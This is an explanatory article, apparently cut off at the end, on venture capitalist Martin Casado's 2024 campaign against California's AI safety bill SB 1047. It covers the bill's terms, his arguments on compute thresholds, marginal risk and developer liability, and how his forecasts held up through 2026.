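# Martin Casado's campaign against California's SB 1047

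## Martin Casado, SB 1047 and his public campaign in 2024

Martin Casado is a computer scientist and a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. In 2024 he became one of the most visible opponents of SB 1047, California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Casado mainly argued that nobody had yet shown AI to be more dangerous than other software, and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models for others to build on.

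### Background and stake in the outcome

Casado's field is computer networking and distributed systems, in which many machines work together. He began his doctorate at Stanford in 2003, as he recalled in *AI Safety Regulations*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview. He later co-founded Nicira, a networking company that VMware bought in 2012, and then joined a16z, where he leads investment in infrastructure, which includes AI models and other technical layers beneath consumer applications. He has also worked on nuclear weapons, and at Stanford he helped create and teach a course on cybersecurity policy with William Perry, who was defence secretary under President Clinton.

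Casado had a financial stake in the bill. In the same interview he said that a16z probably held the largest portfolio of AI companies. Two months later he spoke on *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, an episode of the podcast that Sriram Krishnan hosts with Aarthi Ramamurthy. He said he personally worked with several private companies that would soon carry out training runs costing $100 million, the threshold at which the bill began to apply. He called his view of that threshold "fairly biased" for this reason.

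### What the final bill required

SB 1047 would have applied to very few developers. A model counted as a "covered model" only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further, became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible.

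From 2027 a state agency could have changed the two operation counts, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation. A model had to meet both an operation count and a dollar amount to be covered. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, pointed out in his clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047* that the agency could therefore exempt more models by raising the operation count, but could never extend the bill to models that cost less than $100 million to train.

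The developer of a covered model had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down every copy under its own control;
- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish it with sensitive parts removed;
- test the model for its ability to cause "critical harm" and publish the results;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

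SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

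The state's Attorney General would enforce the bill, and could seek damages and a fine if a developer failed to take reasonable care and a critical harm followed. The fine was 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If no harm had occurred or was imminent, the main remedy was a court order to fix the problem. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of very large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

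Casado told Krishnan's listeners that under the bill "a state entity somewhere" would audit large models, and that developers would be liable if they neglected best practices. The first claim does not match the final bill, under which developers would have hired private auditors and a state board would have written the rules for the audits. The second somewhat overstates the bill's standard of reasonable care, which means the precautions a sensible developer would take, not necessarily the best in the industry. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of an early version that state law already held people responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of "ordinary care".

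He did have an excuse for speaking loosely. He called the bill "such a moving target", and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. The largest changes came from the Assembly's Appropriations Committee in mid-August, many of them suggested by the AI company Anthropic. The amendments required developers to take reasonable care, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. They also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state, dropped plans for a new regulatory office called the Frontier Model Division, and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning became permanent. A harm now counted only if the developer's own conduct had caused or materially enabled it. Anyone who warned in June about perjury charges or a new regulator was therefore describing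 provisions that were removed before the bill reached the governor.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In the release *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office gave the threshold as 10^26 operations and estimated that such a training run would cost $100 million. A later version of the bill made that cost a separate condition. The Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, the Senate approved the amendments by 30 to 9 the next day, and the bill reached Newsom on 9 September. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and ignored how people used them.

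Published accounts disagree about the Assembly vote. Wiener's office announced 49 to 15 that day in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, while the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 ayes, which matches the other common figure of 48 to 16. Both tallies add up to 64, so one member switching from aye to no would explain the difference. The Assembly allows members to add or change votes after the roll call if the outcome stays the same. Some members seem to have done so, since Sriram and his co-host, writing minutes after the vote, reported that the bill had passed with the minimum number of votes, which is 41 in the 80-member Assembly. The later figure of 48 to 16 is the better one to use.

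### The Senate statement and the "black box" claim

Casado was arguing against AI regulation before the bill existed. On 6 December 2023 he took part in a session on "doomsday scenarios" at the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer convened to inform the US Senate. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) argued that predictions of doom were themselves dangerous because they came with "minimal or no data" and could frighten legislators into bad rules. Most of the statement defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which Casado calls open source. He argued that restricting them would leave the technology to a few large corporations and shut out academics who cannot afford to train their own. He added that heavy regulation in general would help China catch up.

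He also argued that open software is safer because thousands of people can inspect it for flaws. This argument is hard to apply to AI because a language model consists largely of billions of numbers set during training, and researchers cannot tell from those numbers why the model behaves as it does. Engineers call this the "black box" problem. Casado addressed it only briefly, stating that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem."

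That claim was false. His firm, a16z, had made it in nearly the same words a month earlier, in an open letter to President Biden, and later repeated it to the UK Parliament. The letter's signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research into the inner workings of models, objected that almost any machine learning researcher should have known better. Carmack then said that he "hadn't proofread" the text and called the statement "clearly incorrect".

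By early June 2024, about six months after the Senate forum, Casado had also acknowledged under pressure that the claim was untrue. The concession did not spread as widely as the claim. In *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of a16z's campaign from August 2024, Garrison Lovely reported that Casado still had the claim pinned to his X profile. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, there was no known correction from the firm or the signatories to either government. The site supports a book that warns of human extinction from AI, so it is not neutral, but the field agrees with it on the science. In a 2025 essay tracing the first attempts to understand the inner workings of models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still treated their opacity as an urgent unsolved problem.

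After the retraction, Casado defended open models with a different argument. Nathan Labenz, the host of Cognitive Revolution, told him that people can read ordinary source code to look for hidden malicious behaviour but cannot do this with a model. Casado answered that compiled programs have the same problem, because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. He said people deal with this by getting software from sources they trust, such as an app store, and could do the same with models. This is a much better argument than the one he gave the Senate, because here he admits that models are opaque and denies only that the problem is new. But it weakens his earlier case for openness. If a model is as hard to inspect as a compiled program, publishing its parameters lets outsiders test it but does not expose its flaws to readers as publishing source code does.

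### The campaign against the bill

Casado later complained that SB 1047 had been "kept pretty secret until pretty late in process", but it was public from the start. Wiener had filed an outline of his plans the previous September, and his February release carried endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in AI. Most of the industry overlooked the bill, however. Midha and Harris (2024) said in a16z's podcast *California's Senate Bill 1047* that it had drawn little attention until the Senate passed it almost unanimously.

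In March, Casado was still focused on federal policy. He interviewed Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, at an a16z event for *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*. By the end of April, he had turned to California and was posting against SB 1047 on X. He was one of dozens of developers, investors and commentators who attacked the bill there that week. Some objected to the burden it would place on developers, while others objected to its effect on open source or said it might drive companies out of the state.

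His fullest statement of his views came on 28 June, when Cognitive Revolution released the Labenz interview. Labenz had planned to move quickly to regulation, but the two spent about an hour on how powerful AI was likely to become, because their disagreement over policy turned out to depend on it. Casado expected steady progress with no sudden jump, following the pattern of self-driving cars. A Stanford team won a desert race for driverless vehicles in the mid-2000s, and many people thought the problem was nearly solved; some twenty years and close to $100 billion later, he said, robotaxis still cost far more to run than Uber's human drivers. Rare situations are harder to automate than common ones, and he thought that most new situations are rare. A reader who accepts this will see little reason to write special law for AI. Labenz disagreed, and thought that a system which merely chose its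 next action better than a person would already be enough to call for safeguards.

The two were closer on policy. Casado did not object to the voluntary safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, under which a company tests for dangerous abilities and, in Anthropic's case, promises to stop scaling up if it cannot manage them. He objected to governments imposing such rules on startups and academics. That summer, he and Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also published an essay in *The Economist* calling for AI code to remain open.

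Krishnan and Ramamurthy recorded their conversation with Casado about a week before the Assembly vote and released it on the day of the vote. The setting was friendly, as Krishnan was a partner at a16z and told listeners at the outset that he opposed the bill, though he did put several of its supporters' arguments to Casado. Casado sounded discouraged, even though Nancy Pelosi and OpenAI had both recently come out against SB 1047. He said that every founder he had spoken to was against it and that Wiener was "simply not listening". Some founders did support the bill, however, and Wiener's February release quotes two of them, Evan Conrad of the San Francisco Compute Company and Eric Ries of Answer.AI. The bill had also just gone through its most substantial round of concessions to industry, although these were made to Anthropic and fell well short of what Casado wanted.

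Casado briefly continued to discuss AI regulation after the veto. In *Fortune* on 14 December, he welcomed the outcome and warned that hundreds of other AI bills were moving through state legislatures (Casado, 2024). Days earlier, the same magazine had run a profile in which he said he no longer wanted to drive the AI regulation conversation (Brice, 2024).

### His motives and his firm's lobbying

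Casado described himself to Krishnan as "a moderate centrist Democrat" who disliked politics. He said he had last spoken out as a student, about 25 years earlier, when governments were trying to restrict cryptography and control the early internet. Much of his thinking about AI comes from that period. The internet of the 1990s posed concrete dangers. The Morris worm, a self-copying program, had disabled computers across the network in 1988, and the United States was becoming more exposed than its rivals because it relied on the network more. As he remembers it, policymakers debated these dangers and chose to regulate what people did with the technology while leaving the technology open. He saw no comparable evidence of danger from AI, so he saw no reason to treat it more strictly.

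He was just as firm that he acted for himself. "Nobody has told me to do this," he said, specifically ruling out the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Nothing on record contradicts him, and his irritation sounds real. He questioned the other side's motives, calling the bill "a political gambit by one person", which is hard to reconcile with its large majorities in both houses.

But a16z was also running its own campaign. According to Lovely, the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, urged voters to press their representatives, and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. It also sent Wiener its objections in writing, and he answered them in a public letter. Anjney Midha, another general partner, argued against the bill on the firm's podcast three weeks before Casado's interview with Labenz. Casado may well have needed no instructions, since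 his employer wanted the same result. The "black box" passage in his Senate statement follows a16z's letter to Biden so closely that one was probably adapted from the other, or both from a common draft.

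## His case against compute thresholds

Casado thought that SB 1047's basic mistake was its compute threshold, the condition that a model's training take more than 10^26 operations. He made his case to Nathan Labenz in June 2024, to Sriram Krishnan in August and to readers of *Fortune* in December, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The amount of computation that goes into a model says nothing about how dangerous the model is.
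2. Technology soon overtakes any fixed number that lawmakers write down.
3. A new technology needs new rules only if it brings marginal risk, a danger beyond what existing tools already pose, and nobody has shown that AI does.
4. Lawmakers should therefore regulate harmful uses of AI within the existing law on software, and pay for research on marginal risk.

Casado's case depends mostly on his argument about marginal risk. If that argument was right, California had no reason to pass a special law, whatever threshold it chose. Without it, his objections to size and fixed numbers are only reasons to choose a better threshold.

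### Size and danger

Casado told Sriram Krishnan that there was not "a shred of evidence" linking safety to the number of training operations. He said someone could spend $1 million training a model on classified material to do something very dangerous, while someone else could spend $100 million on a harmless one. He called size and danger "orthogonal axes". He also argued that a large general model is poor at producing anything new because it averages over everything in its data, while a small model built for one harmful purpose could be a real threat. On this view, the bill placed its burden on the safer project and left the more dangerous one unregulated.

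His examples are sound, but they prove less than he wanted. They show that some small models are dangerous and some large ones are harmless, which a supporter of the bill could easily accept. Size and danger would be unrelated only if a model's size were no guide to what it can do, and Casado did not believe that. On Cognitive Revolution he complained that each further improvement in a model costs about ten times as much as the last. That complaint is about price, but it assumes that more computation makes a model more capable. Krishnan, putting the supporters' case to him, said that the largest models were also the most sophisticated, and asked why the state should not "play it safe" with a small set of checks on those alone.

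The threshold also spared nearly everyone else. A rule based on directly measured danger would have required testing every model, including those of the academics and startups Casado wanted to protect. He also objected that the legal definition of AI was broad enough to include all non-trivial software. He had a point, since the August text covered any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. But no ordinary program takes 10^26 operations to train, so the threshold he rejected excluded ordinary software despite the broad definition.

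Small models built for a dangerous purpose were a real gap in SB 1047, which would have left them to other laws. The bill addressed cases where a company releases a general model without meaning harm and the model, or someone using it, then causes a disaster.

### Fixed numbers and falling prices

Casado reminded Krishnan that governments had tried "size limits on compute" in the late 1990s and had given up. He seems to have meant American export controls on fast computers, whose limits ordinary machines kept exceeding. He was more favorable to hardware controls by December, when he wrote in his *Fortune* op-ed, *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024), that export restrictions on chips had produced "limited but likely positive outcomes". But those restrictions also depend on performance limits that become outdated.

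His objection works well against a bare count of operations, such as the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. SB 1047 paired that count with a minimum cost of $100 million, which changes the result. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours;
- 69.4 million chip-hours × $2 = about $139 million.

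A run just above 10^26 operations therefore meets both tests. If the rental price halves, the same run costs $69 million, and the bill no longer covers an identical model.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Size of run above which the bill applies |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 operations |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 operations |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 operations |

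The bill's compute threshold therefore rises as computation gets cheaper, whereas the export limits of the 1990s stayed fixed until ordinary machines exceeded them. Zvi was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. For that to happen, the first price above would have to fall by just over a quarter. Reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million at the first price and $21 million at the second, so the $10 million floor would make no difference until the first price had fallen by about three quarters.

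Casado also complained that nobody knew how to count the $100 million, including whether it covered one training run or several and how it applied to a model that a company had been improving for five years. The August text resolved part of this by counting only the cost of computation, at average cloud prices when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed them. Salaries and the rest of a startup's budget did not count. The definition did not specify how to treat abandoned runs.

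He made a bolder forecast about the 10^26 figure, telling Krishnan that the industry had caught up with the number in the executive order "within a year and a half" and that even small companies had reached it very quickly. The order was ten months old at the time. Laboratories usually keep their training computation secret, so outsiders can't check every company, but the best evidence since then suggests he was wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If one of the richest laboratories in the field mostly stayed below that threshold in 2026, small companies are unlikely to have crossed it in 2024.

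*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's clarification that the disclosed figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. In the replies, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" in the disclosure allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

The threshold was meant to pick out the most capable models, but it would have missed several of them, because better algorithms now produce more capable models with the same computation. Casado was right that the number would go out of date, but he expected it to cover small companies, and instead it would have missed frontier models from a large one. California could not easily have fixed this under SB 1047. Lowering the operation count to 10^25 would not have been enough, because a run of that size costs about $14 million at the first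 price above, far below the bill's fixed $100 million condition.

Anthropic still considers computation relevant, unlike Casado, who claims that a model's size has nothing to do with its danger. Kaplan called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a rule based on 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, and McCandlish wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how much they speed up research.

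### Marginal risk and the internet

Casado argued that anyone who wants new rules for AI must first show that AI "changes what you can do relative to software connected to a network". He told Labenz about a scam that targeted his father in the autumn of 2023, while Casado was in Japan. A caller convinced his father that Casado was in prison, and his father was about to leave the house with $10,000 to get him out. Casado blamed a deepfake and said so on X, but the police told him that they knew the gang and that the caller was a person muffling his own voice. Casado said AI could have done the same thing, but the crime did not need it.

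He thought the early internet had met this standard, as the Morris worm showed, but AI had not. He told Sriram that even Dawn Song thought it was too early to make policy, because marginal risk was still a research question. Song is a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed the bill.

By Casado's own account, the internet brought new risks, and policymakers still regulated only what people did with it. If the internet is the precedent, proof of a new risk from AI would not justify rules for model developers either, so the evidence he asked supporters for need not have changed his answer. In his *Fortune* op-ed, he defined marginal risk as a new class of risk "that requires a paradigmatic shift in policy", which makes it true by definition that policy should not change without marginal risk. His definition also leaves out a familiar danger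 that becomes much cheaper or faster to create, which can do as much damage as a new one.

Labenz came closer to what would have persuaded Casado. Casado had cited CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, as a powerful technology that scientists largely policed themselves (many countries ban its use to make heritable changes in people). Labenz replied with gene drives, which use CRISPR to copy an edit into both chromosomes of a pair, so it spreads through a whole population over generations. Casado agreed gene drives called for different treatment and said he would support controls on any single mechanism with "massive destructive power", as with nuclear weapons, where a chain reaction grows exponentially. He said computer systems had never behaved that way and nothing suggested they would.

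Supporters of SB 1047 also objected to waiting for proof because the first proof might be a catastrophe. Krishnan put it to Casado that even a one or two percent chance of building something smarter than people might justify precautions. Zvi warned the industry that if AI caused a disaster before any rules were in place, legislators would write new ones in a hurry, and companies would like those "a hell of a lot less". Casado answered the general point on Cognitive Revolution, calling it "almost like a moral bad" to give up a technology's benefits for fear of harms that nobody had demonstrated. This is a serious argument against a ban or a long delay, but a weaker one against requiring companies to test a model and write down a safety plan, unless those requirements would have stopped companies from releasing models at all.

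The bill also accounted for marginal risk more than Casado acknowledged. It exempted harm from information available elsewhere, which applied the idea to each incident. The test results it required developers to publish would also have contributed to the research he wanted, and the companies training the largest models were the best placed to supply such data.

### Can developers predict what a model will do?

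Labenz took up Casado's challenge to show that AI was different in kind. Engineers design ordinary software to do particular things, he said, but they train language models, generally without knowing in advance what the models will be able to do, and they still have no thorough account of those abilities at release. He thought companies were putting so much work into the later stages of training partly to control their models, and that this was "only sort of working".

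Casado replied that this had been true of every large system he had worked on. Nobody knew what would happen when children, businesses or power grids went on the internet. The engineers who designed its basic protocols worried about congestion collapse, in which many machines back off at once, retry together and bring the network down. They could not prove that it would not happen. Engineers developed methods for coping with such surprises, he said, and would develop more for AI.

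Casado was right that unpredictable behaviour did not begin with language models, and that is a reason not to panic about surprises. But the designers of a network protocol knew what each machine was supposed to do, and were uncertain only about what millions of machines and people would do together. With a language model, the uncertainty begins with a single product, while it is still on the developer's own computers. A company can reduce that uncertainty by testing before release, as SB 1047 would have required, and Casado's reply does not justify skipping those tests.

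### Regulating uses

When Krishnan's co-host asked what he would do instead, Casado first said he would pay for research on marginal risk. He conceded that the research might not arrive in time, and said that in that case he would regulate applications. He named deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and the leaking of personal data from models, none of which requires a large model.

These are real harms, and a law on them could have been passed alongside SB 1047, but they overlap very little with the bill's critical harms. Mass murder and attacks on power grids are already crimes, so banning the use of AI for them would add little, and a penalty after the event does not help if the harm is as large as the bill's supporters feared. Supporters wanted the developer to act earlier, while it could still test the model and decide whether to release it.

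By the end of the year, Casado was also less worried about deepfakes, one of his own examples. In August he said that they could have political and social consequences. In December he cited the fear that they would skew the presidential election as a false alarm, and wrote that he had not seen "a single meaningful example" of it. He made a similar point about GPT-2, a 2019 language model that many people had called too dangerous to release, pointing out that companies had since run far more powerful models for years with little effect on security. Both examples show that people who warn about AI are sometimes wrong, but they concern particular fears about weaker models and cannot show that later models will be safe.

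### His forecasts, two years on

Much of Casado's case depended on his expectation that AI progress would slow. He told Sriram that the models "do seem to be slowing down", that computer systems always follow an S-shaped curve, and that economists who projected endless growth had misunderstood them. He was wrong about the timing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests into one index and finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. It dates the acceleration to April 2024, four months before he spoke. The research group METR measures how long a task a model can complete. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of METR's tests. METR's researchers found no slowdown in late 2026 either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities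 are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Casado had allowed that a flattening curve can rise again "on new fixes". Something like that happened in September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Epoch AI found that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 for models without that ability. But a slowdown that a new method can reverse within weeks is a poor reason to delay regulation.

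His claim that no new kind of threat had appeared has held up better, though that depends on what counts as new. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking ability, put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known software flaws, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The evidence for a leap in finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose far above its 2025 level after the model's release, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Mozilla compared the model to an elite security researcher and said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw.

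That last finding supports Casado's case. However, Mythos Preview completed every stage of a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, and no other model had done so before. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the simulation, described the model as "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It is hard to argue that existing software could already carry out a long intrusion by itself. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such abilities would force companies to patch flaws much faster.

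Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that American adults were no more likely to face a cyber incident than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June. This is good evidence against claims of an immediate wave of attacks. It is weaker evidence that the models' hacking abilities are harmless, because Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking.

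His statement to Labenz that there was "zero evidence" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones, no longer holds as he put it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. METR examined the question with unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible readings.

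Some evidence also supports Casado. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic, after interviewing the people involved, credited human research for the jump to Mythos Preview. Models were doing a growing share of the work by the summer of 2026, but the year's most striking advance does not seem to have come from them. Their contribution falls short of a self-sustaining loop, though it is far more than Casado expected.

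His prediction about the market has held up better. He offered Labenz a $1 bet that within two years the AI model business would be fairly fragmented, with no clear leader holding 80 percent. He reasoned that leaders pay more and more for each improvement, while rivals catch up cheaply by learning from the leaders' models. Labenz expected fewer companies to compete at the top and was willing to look for a version of the bet he could accept, but they left the terms for later. *The Anthropic trajectory* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts annualised revenue in April 2026 at about $30 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI. Even if those two were the entire market, the leader would have had about 55 percent. A blog is a weak source for such figures, but they would have to be badly wrong for any company to have held 80 percent.

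Casado does not seem to have directly answered the Mythos results or Anthropic's research figures. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a later episode of his firm a16z's podcast, he appeared with Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, and Matt Perault. According to the firm's summary, the three still argued that governments should regulate harmful uses and leave model development alone until they understand marginal risk better.

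## His case on developer liability, open source and startups

Casado wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, and he thought that when someone uses a general model to do harm, the user should be liable. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 he called SB 1047 the worst of several hundred American AI proposals because of its developer liability, which he feared would be like policing software developers.

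Casado expected that a company liable for what strangers do with its model would stop releasing open-weight models, because it cannot supervise people who have downloaded a copy. Startups and academics who cannot afford to train large models would then lose the ones they build on. His prediction depended on SB 1047's liability being broad enough to deter a company such as Meta, and on startups needing the particular models Meta would have withheld.

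### His rule for toolmakers

Nathan Labenz had tested GPT-4 before its release and found that it could run a convincing spear-phishing conversation, a scam tailored to one victim. On Cognitive Revolution he asked Casado whether Meta should bear any responsibility if it released an open-weight model that did the same. Casado replied that, as a rule of thumb, makers of general systems are not liable "unless they were purposely trained for malicious behavior".

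He asked whether Labenz would say the same about a database. He recalled early security scanners such as Nmap, which looks for weak points in a network, and Metasploit, which can attack them. Both criminals and defenders used these tools, and the authorities pursued the criminals. Casado considered his rule stricter than that precedent, because the developers of attack tools had faced no liability, while he would act against anyone who trained a model for crime.

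Labenz then asked about companies that sell automated calling agents, which hold whole phone conversations by themselves. "Why not the telephone company?" Casado replied, adding that Americans do not even hold gun makers liable. Labenz said the United States was an outlier in that.

The scanners are his best comparison, because liability for their developers would have deprived defenders of tools they needed. The telephone comparison is weaker because a telephone company only carries the caller's words, while a calling agent composes the scam. The gun maker comparison is also weaker, because much of American gun makers' protection comes from a 2005 federal statute that exempts them from the way the law normally treats manufacturers.

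Labenz proposed that anyone who offers an autonomous system as a service should make sure it refuses flagrantly criminal requests. "I think that's totally fair," Casado said. He then described a narrower case, in which the company has done nearly all the work of a crime and crime is the product's main use. Labenz's proposal would cover a calling service that mostly books appointments, but Casado's narrower case would not.

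If Casado meant what he first agreed to, he had accepted that the maker of a general tool owes some care while it runs the tool itself. SB 1047's standard of reasonable care is close to this, so the remaining disagreement is over open-weight models, because their makers give up control on release.

### What the state could sue for

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) allowed only the Attorney General to sue a developer over harm from a model. The state could seek ordinary and punitive damages, a fine, and legal costs. For a model that only just met the $100 million condition, the fine was at most about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The bill did not cap damages, which would have mattered far more than the fine after a disaster. A developer could not use a contract to pass its liability on to customers.

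Casado was right that a developer could have to pay for someone else's crime, because critical harm included harm that a model had "materially enabled". But the Attorney General also had to prove that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules, for instance by failing to take reasonable care.

Supporters sometimes made the liability sound narrower than it was. In his public letter of 1 July to a16z and the startup accelerator Y Combinator, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the state could sue only if a developer neglected its precautions and a catastrophe followed. The bill's July text did not limit fines to such cases. Even after the August amendments, a violation could lead to a fine if it caused any death, injury, property damage or theft, or if it posed an imminent threat to public safety.

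In Casado's example, a self-driving car kills someone. One death is far from a critical harm, but under this wording it would satisfy the condition for a fine. The Attorney General would still have to show that the car ran on a covered model or a derivative of one, that the developer had broken a rule, perhaps by keeping a much weaker safety protocol than its rivals, and that this had caused the crash. Since the rules concerned mass casualties and similar disasters, a court might well refuse to connect them with an ordinary accident. Casado had found loose drafting, but the lawsuit he feared was very unlikely.

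### Was the liability new?

Wiener's main reply was that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, whatever the model's size. He wrote that this made the existing liability risk much broader than the one in his bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety who helped shape SB 1047, made the same point on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August. He thought that software companies drew the wrong lesson from Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He said that nothing in the common law exempts a company from liability because a computer caused the harm.

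SB 1047 used a negligence standard, which requires proof that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability, a defendant pays however careful it was. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* illustrates strict liability with a neighbour's dog that damages a car. A LawAI commentary on an earlier version of the bill criticised the use of negligence, arguing that laboratories should pay for the harm they cause whether or not the state can find fault with their safety plans.

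Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered Wiener on 2 August in a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He argued that existing liability was limited because software usually comes with a contract, and a contract generally bars negligence claims for purely economic loss. That rule protects a developer whose customer loses money, but it gives little protection in the cases the bill was mainly concerned with, because people who die in an attack have suffered more than economic loss and have usually signed no contract.

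Calvin said there was "a very real argument" for such a lawsuit, but did not claim it would succeed. If he and Wiener were right about the law, makers of general models would need a new exemption from negligence law to get the protection Casado described, even though Casado presented his rule as a defence of the existing system.

If they were right that victims could already sue on broader grounds, the Attorney General's power to sue added little to what a careless company would owe. Zvi thought the main addition was transparency, because developers would have to publish safety plans. Ramaswamy was right that the protocols and yearly audits were new obligations, and breaking them would give the state new grounds to sue.

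### Would Meta have stopped releasing models?

Casado told Sriram in August that the bill "actually does apply today" and that, if it were in force, one could argue that Meta would not release its open models. His reasons were that Meta's training runs cost more than $100 million and that nobody understood the liability.

Meta's largest model at the time was Llama 3.1 405B, released in July. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

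6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This matches the figure Meta reported and is well under half the 10^26 threshold. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the computation would cost about $53 million. Doubling the price would bring the cost to $106 million, but the model would still be below the threshold for operations. Casado's claim was therefore wrong for the models Meta had released. 80,000 Hours noted on 23 August that no existing model met the bill's conditions.

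His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, warned that at least three models, including Llama 3.1 405B, already exceeded the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to the computation used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, not to the model's original training.

The claim is more plausible for the next generation of models. The firm's letter cited an estimate that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, training a successor to Llama 3.1 a year later would have taken about 1.6 × 10^26 operations and cost more than $200 million at the same price per operation. Meta would therefore soon have had to consider SB 1047 before each major release.

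Casado cited the EU as proof that companies react this way, saying that Meta had withheld its models there because of similar legislation. Meta had withheld a planned multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, but still offered its text-only Llama models to Europeans. It told reporters that its difficulty was with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which limits training on Europeans' data. The case supports his general point that legal uncertainty can stop a release, but it is poor evidence about the effects of a law on catastrophic risk.

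### What the amendments did for open models

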